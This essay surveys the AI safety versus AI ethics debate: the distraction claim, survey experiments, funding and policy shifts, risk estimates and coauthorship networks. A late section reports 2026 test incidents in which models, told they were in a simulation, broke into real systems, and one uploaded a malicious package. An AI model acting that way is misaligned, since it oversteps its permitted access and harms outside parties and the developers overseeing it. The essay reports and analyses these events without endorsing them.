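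The four authors agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, and pointed out that they had themselves proposed watermarking in 2021. But Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and steered people towards imaginary "powerful digital minds".

They treated this framing as a harm in itself. People discussing what a digital mind might do are less likely to ask which company released a faulty product. The framing also gives authority to whoever introduced it. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation,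 which gave about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer (*That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*).

The Future of Life Institute answered the same day. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) called discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers "deeply concerning", and listed measures against them that the institute had supported, including the EU's AI Act. It also described present and future dangers as "not mutually exclusive". This is a good answer to the charge that the institute didn't care about present harms, but an organisation can care about bias and still draw reporters' attention away from it.

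### Nature's editorial

In June 2023 the journal Nature sided with the critics in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its editors gave two reasons. Talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to race to build them, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also lets a narrow group of executives and engineers dominate the discussion and leaves other communities out.

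The philosopher Huw Price objected to the tone and confidence of Nature's editors. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while engineers consulted by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. In 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, warned against launching in cold weather. NASA officials objected to a delay, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven. Price doubts that Nature's editors had the expertise to dismiss a warning from leading AI scientists about a much larger disaster.

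Even if Price is right about this, that does not answer the distraction claim, because whether a danger is real does not determine whether it takes attention from other dangers. Price accepts that time and money are limited but thinks this is a reason to plan for both kinds of risk together.

The suggestion that doomsday talk suits the industry is also weaker than it sounds, because companies can apparently use arguments about present harms too. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, urged people to concentrate on "current problems" instead of "speculative future risks". Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, by a writer who belongs to the AI safety community, suggests that Meta gained from keeping the two groups at odds.

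### What would count as a distraction?

Suppose a newspaper prints 100 stories about AI in a month, 20 of them about bias. In the month after the pause letter, it prints 300, 40 of them about bias. The number of stories about bias has doubled, but their share has fallen from 20% to about 13%. Each side could cite these figures, but the distraction claim depends on how many stories about bias the paper would have printed if nobody had mentioned extinction, which the figures don't show.

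The claim also covers several possible effects. Talk of catastrophe might make the public worry less about present harms, draw money and staff away from the people who work on them, or change what governments do. Any of these could happen without the others, and the evidence for each is very different.

### Do headlines about extinction make people care less about bias?

The best evidence concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

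Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

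The headlines about extinction did what anyone would expect to beliefs about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows what the same headlines did to ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change compared with no headlines | Adjusted p-value |
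|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First: 3,000 Americans, February 2024 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third: 4,800 Americans, June 2024 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, May 2024 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
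| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four of these would appear to be supported by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically significant. The one decrease, of 0.42 points in the second experiment, narrowly misses significance. It did not reappear in the larger third experiment, so it may well have been chance. But the third experiment wasn't an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and everyone rated every outcome, whereas earlier participants had rated one of each kind.

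People thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were really picturing the end of humanity. This suggests that a ten-point scale doesn't capture the difference between a serious problem and human extinction.

These experiments are strong evidence that people who hear about extinction don't stop caring about discrimination, but weaker evidence about whether they pay less attention to it. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants directly about present harms, which reminded them of those harms. A voter who has read about extinction for months may still call bias a serious problem when a researcher asks, but never bring it up with a politician. The control group also read nothing, whereas an editor who puts extinction at the top of a real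 front page has to leave out another story.

A smaller survey of 82 students, which Daniel Friedrich ran for a course on AI governance in late 2023, had similar results. Students who were more worried about AI safety also tended to be more worried about bias (a correlation of 0.28). Those who answered questions about safety first were no less concerned about bias afterwards, and they supported policies against it somewhat more. Because the sample was so small, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47. It might also reflect only a general unease about technology.

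### Did the money go elsewhere?

Money is scarce in a way that worry is not, so a trade-off is more plausible here. If talk of extinction had quickly ruined fundraising for AI ethics, its main supporters should have given less in 2023. Grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations went the other way:

| Funder and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, to Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years |
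| Ford, to Gebru's institute, DAIR | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years |
| MacArthur, to AI for the People | $200,000 over two years | $350,000 over two years |

In November 2023, ten American philanthropies also promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they didn't say over how many years.

These figures rule out a sudden collapse but little else. Foundations often take months to arrange a grant, and MacArthur may have approved its 2023 grant before the pause letter appeared. ChatGPT had also made all AI issues more urgent to funders. The grants might have been even larger if the year's news had been about wrongful arrests.

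It also matters where the money for AI safety would otherwise have gone. Much of it comes from effective altruists, whose other main causes included global poverty. If they had never worried about AI, they would probably have bought more mosquito nets rather than more audits of hiring software. Government research budgets and donors who start out undecided between AI problems are better tests of whether concern about catastrophe takes money from work on present harms.

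Data on public attention in 2023 have similar problems. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and for most of the best-known ethics organisations were higher after the spring's wave of extinction stories than before it. A statistical model can try to separate the effect of those stories from that of general interest in AI. In one model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk goes with rises of 0.4 in searches for Emily Bender and 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, and with falls of 0.3 for "copyright" and 0.1 for "AI ethics". Most of the other estimates are indistinguishable from zero.

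The model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely. News about a single lawsuit or new product could have changed the volume of several searches at once. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan also gained Twitter followers unusually fast around this time, but all three were publicly disputing the warnings of catastrophe, so some of their new followers may have come for that argument and learned little about bias.

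Staff are even harder to count. Price mentions a 2023 Washington Post article on how Stanford and other elite universities became "fixated on the AI apocalypse". A student who joins an AI safety group at Stanford might otherwise have studied fairness or gone to work for a bank.

### How bias left the official lists

Governments have changed their priorities more visibly than the public has. At first, official attention to catastrophe seemed to leave room for present harms. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive".

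The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the same week as Biden's order. Three of the four sessions on risks dealt mainly with catastrophes. The organisers said they didn't mean to minimise bias and discrimination, which they thought existing national and international bodies could handle better. The government then launched its AI Safety Institute to examine "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" among the subjects of the institute's early tests. When a parliamentary committee chair asked Matt Clifford, an adviser on the summit, whether unacceptable bias was a safety risk, he said it was.

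On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in a new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (UK government, 2025) that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the staff had "always focussed on" (Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). That claim is hard to reconcile with the plans of 2023. Kyle also said his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, for instance through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

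Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told The Independent that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). A competition for new ideas can't replace a team that tests unreleased models, though moving work on bias to another part of a department could be a sensible division of labour.

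In the United States, officials dropped the language of safety and fairness together. In new guidance for research partners of its AI Safety Institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", according to *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science* (Smith, 2025). FedScoop reports that the administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

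In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order instructing federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. His main example was a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its pictures. He also listed "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are basic concepts in much research on algorithmic bias, among the ideas he considered distorting. In the order, "bias" mostly means a political slant, so a developer who corrects a model's stereotypes could reduce bias in the researchers' sense while adding bias in the order's sense.

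The order applies only to what the government buys. Trump's wider AI plan, published the same day, went further and directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks, according to Brookings. In May 2026, NIST announced six working groups for its AI consortium, which had just dropped "Safety" from its name. One group has "Bias Effects" in its title, but its job is to make language models more reliable for intelligence analysts, and NIST's description of it doesn't mention discrimination.

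### Bias in the international reports

The summit at Bletchley Park also led to a series of scientific reviews chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The first, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), listed biased outputs alongside deepfakes and scams as harms that AI was already causing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described methods for reducing bias among the main technical responses to risk.

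Both sides of the British dispute accurately cited the 2025 report. Birtwistle's institute, in a statement quoted by UKAuthority, cited the report's finding that AI systems can amplify social and political biases. Kyle (2025), writing to the chair of a parliamentary committee, cited its warning that danger might come from the models themselves and not only from people who misuse them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, focuses on "emerging risks", which it defines as those that arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do. Some of these risks are already causing harm, so the definition can include a biased chatbot. But software was discriminating long before today's general-purpose AI existed, and a simple risk score like COMPAS isn't general-purpose AI. A minister who treated the report as a complete list of AI risks would miss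 most of the cases that made algorithmic bias a public issue.

### Who took bias off the list?

Partisan politics explains the Trump administration's retreat from AI fairness much better than the pause letter does. The administration removed "safety" and "fairness" from the same list, which we would not expect if AI safety advocates had persuaded it to neglect fairness. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, including both its rules on dangerous models and its civil-rights provisions. He made his motives fairly clear when he signed an executive order on AI in July, saying "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

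Britain is harder to judge. Kyle said that the institute would study "the most serious risks", a ranking much like the one Geoffrey Hinton had given on CNN. Fear of catastrophe had helped create the institute, and may have made it seem natural to leave bias to others. But the officials who founded it at the height of that fear had included bias in its work.

The timing suggests another influence. Kyle announced the change in the same week that Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance had called for less regulation, as Fortune (2025) reports. The announcement was mostly about weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and images of child abuse, and didn't mention losing control of AI, which Kyle raised only in his later statement and letter. His pairing of "bias" with "freedom of speech" would also have made sense to American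 politicians who regarded work on bias as censorship. This doesn't prove that he was trying to please them, but national security and relations with Washington seem at least as likely to have prompted the change as worries about extinction.

Industry lobbying may have mattered more than advocacy by either group. According to Transformer, companies and trade associations accounted for two thirds of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023. Lobbyists who oppose regulation in general have no reason to make an exception for rules about bias.

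### What would test the rest of the claim?

One part of the distraction claim is refuted, at least for brief exposure to news, because reading about extinction does not make people noticeably less worried about present harms. Whether attention to catastrophe affects budgets, careers and official agendas remains an open question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same interpretation of Hoes and Gilardi's results, and contrasts them with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

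Researchers could test this more directly. They could count stories about bias in the weeks around a burst of news about extinction, and compare that with the count around equally big AI news of another kind. In an experiment, they could ask people to name the AI problems that worry them, without giving them a list. Foundations could publish the applications they turned down as well as the ones they funded, which would show whether projects on bias began losing funding to projects on catastrophe. Universities could record what doctoral students planned to study when they arrived and what they ended up studying.

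For governments, the most useful records are probably internal. The distraction claim would look considerably stronger if they showed that officials at the British institute were already moving people off bias work in 2024, before the change of administration in Washington, and weaker if the staff working on bias were still there in January 2025 and gone by March.

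## Would the two groups still disagree if they reasoned in the same way?

Even if warnings about catastrophe didn't draw officials away from work on bias, people in AI safety and AI ethics would probably still disagree about which problem matters more. Decoupling may explain some of that disagreement, but people who reason in the same way can still reach different conclusions if they start from different estimates of the risk, care about different things or distrust each other's motives.

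### A thousandfold difference

Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people now alive. The number of lives it saves in expectation, meaning the average weighted by probability, is:

8 billion × credence that AI will cause extinction × 1/10

Someone with a credence of 10% gets 80 million lives, and someone with a credence of 0.01% gets 80,000. The first will think hardly anything else a government could do is as important, while the second may see the policy as one good cause among many. They have done the same calculation, and neither cares more about strangers or is better at setting context aside.

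Real estimates also differ widely, though by less than that. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants, all experts in relevant subjects, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting events, put it at 0.12%. If we treat these as estimates of extinction, the policy would save 160 million lives by the worried group's estimate and 960,000 by the sceptics'.

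This is evidence against the theory that reasoning style explains the dispute. Superforecasters are practised at breaking down questions and giving numerical answers, and both groups agreed to argue in those terms, but their estimates still differed by a factor of about 170. The project shows that a shared style isn't enough for agreement. However, it had only 22 participants, and the sceptics weren't AI ethics researchers, so it doesn't show that style plays no part in the disagreement between AI safety and AI ethics. Style might also affect the estimates themselves, because a person who distrusts long arguments about unprecedented events will tend to arrive at a lower number.

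Part of the disagreement is about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Someone who expects the danger in 2400 could accept most of the argument that it is real and still want to spend this year's money on something else.

Familiarity with the arguments may matter too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Perhaps the arguments persuade people who read them, or perhaps people who find catastrophe implausible don't read any further.

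### Facts, forecasts or values?

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied why guests disagreed in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, which features many scientists and technology executives. They used several language models to break the guests' arguments into premises, which they sorted into definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. Then they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for conflicting premises.

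On existential risk, the disagreements were mostly about forecasts and about cause and effect. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how quickly powerful AI will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AI systems, much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual-motion machine, because he thinks developers would have to write the most complex program ever made without a single bug and keep it that way for a century or more.

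Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes them, says they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements, but he doubts that companionship from a machine is what lonely people are missing.

Koçak and colleagues also checked whether each pair of conclusions conflicted, by asking whether one person could hold both. On existential risk, 82% of pairs conflicted (7,526 of 9,182), compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. Optimists and pessimists usually contradict each other about existential risk, but when they discuss jobs they are often talking about different things.

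The study compares optimists with pessimists, though, not AI safety with AI ethics. Speakers also left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them. And hardly anyone favours extinction, so people arguing only about extinction will seldom disagree over values. They are more likely to disagree over values when they have to choose between preventing extinction and doing something else.

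### Should anyone act on a very small probability?

Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% might accept the calculation and still refuse to base any decision on it. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a mugger who offers to save a trillion lives by magic if you hand over your wallet. If you give him a one in a billion chance of telling the truth, handing it over saves 1,000 lives on average. Almost everyone would keep the wallet, which suggests that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous payoffs is a poor guide to action.

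*A response to Matthews on AI risk* answers that people accept such gambles in politics. A campaign volunteer is very unlikely to change the result of an election, but nobody rules out volunteering just because it combines a low probability with a high payoff. A probability of 0.01% isn't especially small, either. Engineers build some large dams to withstand a flood with about that chance of happening in any given year.

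However, the volunteer and the engineer can consult records of past elections and floods, while no such records exist for AI takeovers. A person who says 0.01% could probably have given equally good reasons for 0.001% or 0.1%, and the policy would then save 8,000 or 800,000 lives.

It is also hard to know whether the policy would help. A pause might give developers time to make AI safer, or it might let a more reckless company catch up. Suppose there is a 51% chance that the policy cuts the risk by a tenth and a 49% chance that it raises the risk by a tenth. On average, it would then cut the risk by only 0.2%. The 80,000 lives fall to 1,600, and the 80 million to 1.6 million.

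People who put the probability at 10% can't dismiss this problem, though 1.6 million lives would still justify a great deal of effort. For people who put it at 0.01%, the problem is a good reason to prefer a policy with proven benefits, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. If nobody can estimate the probability to within a factor of ten, a confident claim that it is negligible is also poorly founded.

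### When priority for the worst off changes the ranking

Utilitarians maximise total well-being, Σuᵢ, where uᵢ is the well-being of person i. Prioritarians maximise Σg(uᵢ), where g rises more slowly the better off a person already is. If g is the square root, raising somebody's well-being from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the total, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds 0.16, so the same improvement counts about two and a half times as much for the person who has less.

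Imagine that a government could spend the money for the extinction policy on replacing biased hospital software instead. This would certainly save 50,000 lives, all of them among the poorest tenth of humanity. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a prioritarian count each life saved in that tenth as three and every other life as one. The hospital policy then scores 150,000. The extinction policy would save people from every group, so its lives count as 1.2 each on average:

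| Credence in extinction | Lives the extinction policy saves in expectation | Better policy if all lives count equally | Prioritarian score of the extinction policy | Better policy for the prioritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80,000,000 | Extinction | 96,000,000 | Extinction |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | Extinction | 96,000 | Hospital |
| 0.001% | 8,000 | Hospital | 9,600 | Hospital |

The choice of values changes the ranking only at a 0.01% probability of extinction, where giving the poorest people's lives about 1.7 times the weight of other lives is enough to reverse it. At 10%, no extra weight could reverse it, because extinction would kill the poorest along with everyone else, and the extinction policy would save 8 million of them in expectation, compared with 50,000 for the hospital policy. Critics who accepted the 10% figure therefore could not reject the extinction policy on the ground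 that the poor should come first, but most critics in AI ethics think the probability is far lower.

Longtermist values make a much larger difference. Suppose that extinction would also prevent 800 billion future lives, and that these count equally. Even at 0.001%, the extinction policy would then save 808,000 lives in expectation, well above the hospital policy's weighted score. To critics of longtermism this looks like the mugger's offer, because a large enough guess about the number of future lives will outweigh any number of people who need help today.

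Some moral views don't fit in the table. A person may think that a hospital must stop turning patients away because it is wronging them, and that the government shouldn't first ask whether the money would save more lives elsewhere. New evidence about superintelligence wouldn't change that person's mind.

### Opponents who are wrong and opponents who are enemies

People also argue differently depending on why they think others disagree with them. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018) popularized a distinction, which he credited to a Reddit user, between mistake theorists and conflict theorists. Mistake theorists treat politics as medicine, where everybody wants to cure society but they disagree because some of them have the wrong diagnosis. Conflict theorists treat politics as war between groups with opposed interests. They think people can offer reasons in a debate,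 but the outcome depends mostly on who has more power.

Alexander uses racism as an example. A mistake theorist thinks of it as a cognitive bias that leads white people to false beliefs. A conflict theorist thinks white racists understand that white supremacy benefits them. The two would probably disagree in a similar way about a discriminatory program. The mistake theorist might call the discrimination a bug, while the conflict theorist might say the program is doing what its buyers want.

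In AI ethics, conflict theorists often ask who gains from talk of extinction. Bristow and colleagues say it benefits AI companies by making their products sound powerful, attracting staff and investors, and encouraging rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Critics also suspect that rich people worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI that would reach them.

People in AI safety usually prefer to argue like mistake theorists, but many turn to conflict theory when they discuss their critics. Bristow and colleagues cite a forum post whose title calls the distraction claim "a thinly-disguised fight over group status/politics". *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes an extreme faction of "AI Risk Deniers" and urges people to call out this denialism as they would denialism about history or health care. Comparing opponents to people who deny historical atrocities is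 a poor way to find out why they disagree.

Conflict theory is sometimes correct. One reader quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018) points out that it works well when a powerful interest controls what the experts say. Another notes that the people those experts deceive are mistaken, and that argument could still win them over. Alexander had imagined a hired scientist with a slick presentation showing that any help for the poor would set off the Yellowstone volcano. A commenter under the original essay added an ending in which the volcano erupts, which illustrates that a warning can be true even if it is very convenient for the person who gives it.

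Opposed interests can't be the whole explanation. The superforecasters had no obvious stake in either field, yet their estimates differed from those of the worried experts by a factor of 170. Company interests don't predict opinions well either. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a warning about extinction, while LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, dismissed the danger.

### The Munk Debate

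LeCun's position is hard to explain if the dispute divides by reasoning style. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He is as technical as anyone in AI safety, and he had asked Timnit Gebru for a "non-emotional and rational" discussion of bias. But he thinks fears of extinction are misplaced. On 22 June 2023, in a public Munk Debate in Toronto, he and Melanie Mitchell opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped lead the campaign for a pause, argued in favour.

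Before the debate, all four gave interviews to The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site. LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem". He compared asking how to make superhuman AI safe before anyone had designed it to asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He thought engineers would build machines with no wish to dominate people, and would abandon the project if they couldn't make it safe, as they had given up on nuclear-powered cars.

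Mitchell's reasons were very different. She said that current systems have no desires of their own and lack the understanding people gain from living in a body and acting on the world. She thought AI could magnify bias and disinformation, but she considered neither an existential threat. She also thought it was "great marketing" for companies to say their systems could destroy humanity.

The two opponents of the motion rejected each other's forecasts. LeCun expected engineers to build superhuman AI step by step and keep it under control. Mitchell saw no evidence that AI would soon become autonomous enough to replace people. A critic would have needed a different argument to persuade each of them.

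LeCun and Bengio disagreed partly over how to use the word "threat". LeCun denied that there was a threat because he expected engineers to deal with it, while Bengio insisted that there was one so that engineers would deal with it. Doctors could disagree in the same way about polio in a country where every child is vaccinated. One might call it a minor threat because the vaccine works, and another might call it a serious threat because people must keep using the vaccine.

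Before the debate, about two-thirds of the audience accepted the motion. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of three percentage points towards LeCun and Mitchell, who therefore won under the rules. The Hub concluded in *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) that only 3% of the audience changed their minds, but more may have done so, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. The voting system failed at the end of the debate, so people voted later by email, and those who replied may not have been typical of the audience.

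Bengio has taken up both concerns, which suggests that they don't require incompatible ways of thinking. He was a driving force behind the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for AI that includes fairness and privacy, years before he became known for warning about extinction. He told The Hub that he had changed his mind about superhuman AI because systems had improved so much simply from more data and computing power.

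### What happened in 2026

Some of the arguments in Toronto depended on how weak AI was then. Mitchell had looked into a widely repeated story that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites. She found that a person had suggested the idea and typed everything in, and that the model couldn't use the web. LeCun said it was hard to keep the best AI system running for an hour without a crash.

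Leading systems now use the web without help and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

AI systems also did things their developers had not intended. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had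 discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests.

In these incidents, human error connected the models to the internet, and the models were pursuing tasks that people had given them, not trying to take over the world. Someone in AI ethics can reasonably see careless companies harming outsiders, which is how the critics of the 2023 pause letter had said AI does damage, while someone in AI safety can just as reasonably see systems that ignored signs that they should stop. But the incidents count against LeCun's expectation that developers would keep new systems in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, until they were safe.

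Suppose such incidents are ten times as likely in a world where AI will eventually cause extinction as in one where it won't. A sceptic's credence of 0.01% should then rise to about 0.1%, and a credence of 10% to about 53%. The sceptic has updated correctly but is still far from agreeing with someone who started at 10%. On the sceptic's new estimate, though, the policy against extinction would save 800,000 lives, enough to beat the hospital policy even if the poorest people's lives count three times as much. A sceptic who thinks careless testing would have produced the same incidents in either world has no reason to change the estimate.

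LeCun's position contains a more specific test. In the same interview he called language models like ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe", and said they would still be unsafe if making them larger could produce human-level intelligence. He thought this wouldn't work, so he wasn't worried, and he bet that better designs would replace such models within five years. That period ends in June 2028, and language models are still the basis of the leading systems. If they reach human-level intelligence before anything replaces them, LeCun's argument implies they will be dangerous.

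### Who changed their minds?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), are probably the best-known critics of AI hype whose position has developed along with the technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they said they would write less about AI's immediate effects and more about its medium-term future. By November 2026, in their joint statement with Rishi Bommasani, they expected AI to keep improving quickly and planned to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that makes AI better. Many forecasts of superintelligence rely on this process.

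Kapoor and colleagues are still far from the usual view in AI safety. They see a "growing chasm" between open-ended work and tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has made rapid progress. The Navier–Stokes result fits this pattern, since a computer can check a proof. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. But the experiment shows only what agents could do in 2026, and the three researchers intend to repeat it with newer models.

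Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit how fast even very capable AI transforms society. AI might discover drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They want to know how to speed up the trials safely, whereas others either assume that superintelligence will make the problem disappear or treat it as a reason to stop the discussion. They regard alignment as only one of many defences and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm. They warned in 2025 that readers who came round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing had perhaps misunderstood it. Their argument doesn't depend on AI being weak, so an impressive model doesn't refute it.

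*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from the safety side, suggests that their 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. This may be true of some readers, but it doesn't answer the argument about slow institutions, just as the suspicion about marketing doesn't answer Bengio.

Other critics did not move towards AI safety after the summer of 2026. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) wrote in late September that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" that month's discussion of AI. He names a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as one of the causes. But he objects mainly to the language of rogue minds and superintelligence, which he thinks misdirects public concern and policy. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, rejects even Narayanan and Kapoor's milder label, "normal technology".

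Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" was already a marketing term in the 1950s, when researchers needed a name that would unite diverse projects and appeal to funders. This could be true however well the programs work, so benchmark results can't refute it. But what the programs are called doesn't affect how dangerous they are, and someone who dislikes the term can still ask what happens when a program breaks into a computer that its developers never meant it to reach.

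Many objections from AI ethics concern what AI does to people when it works. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) covers lost skills, displaced workers, environmental damage and the loss of users' control over their own decisions. It also objects that chatbots don't meet their users' needs. Better models might fix that problem, but they could make several of the others worse. A company that replaces a translator with a chatbot won't have to hire the translator back if the chatbot translates well.

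## How much do the two groups engage with each other, and what has helped?

Two large studies of published research suggest that people in AI safety and AI ethics seldom read each other's work or write papers together, though both studies have weaknesses that could exaggerate the gap. Disagreeing about forecasts and values doesn't rule out either activity, and researchers have been proposing ways to close the gap since at least 2019, but there is little evidence about which of them work.

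### Who writes papers with whom?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. A paper counted as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. They classified each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

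Roytburg and Miller built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1% of the links join people from the same field.

The 83.1% needs to be compared with what we would expect by chance, which they don't report. But they do report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links are with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are with other ethics researchers. The three percentages are consistent if every author counted belongs to one field or the other. In that case, about half of the links would be within a field if people chose co-authors without regard to field. The actual share is well above that, so researchers do seem to prefer co-authors from their own field.

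However, 51% of the authors in the network are mixed, and Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left them out of the count or assigned each to a side. If they left them out, the 83.1% describes fewer than half of the regular authors and omits the people most likely to connect the fields. "Mixed" is a loose label, because a single ethics keyword can qualify someone who otherwise writes only about safety. Still, if half of the regular authors don't fit neatly into either camp, the network is weak evidence of two separate camps.

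Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small elite. They found that 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher pass through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people. They compared this with two kinds of artificial network. In one, they kept all the links but shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random. In the other, they rewired the links at random but kept the number of links per author the same.

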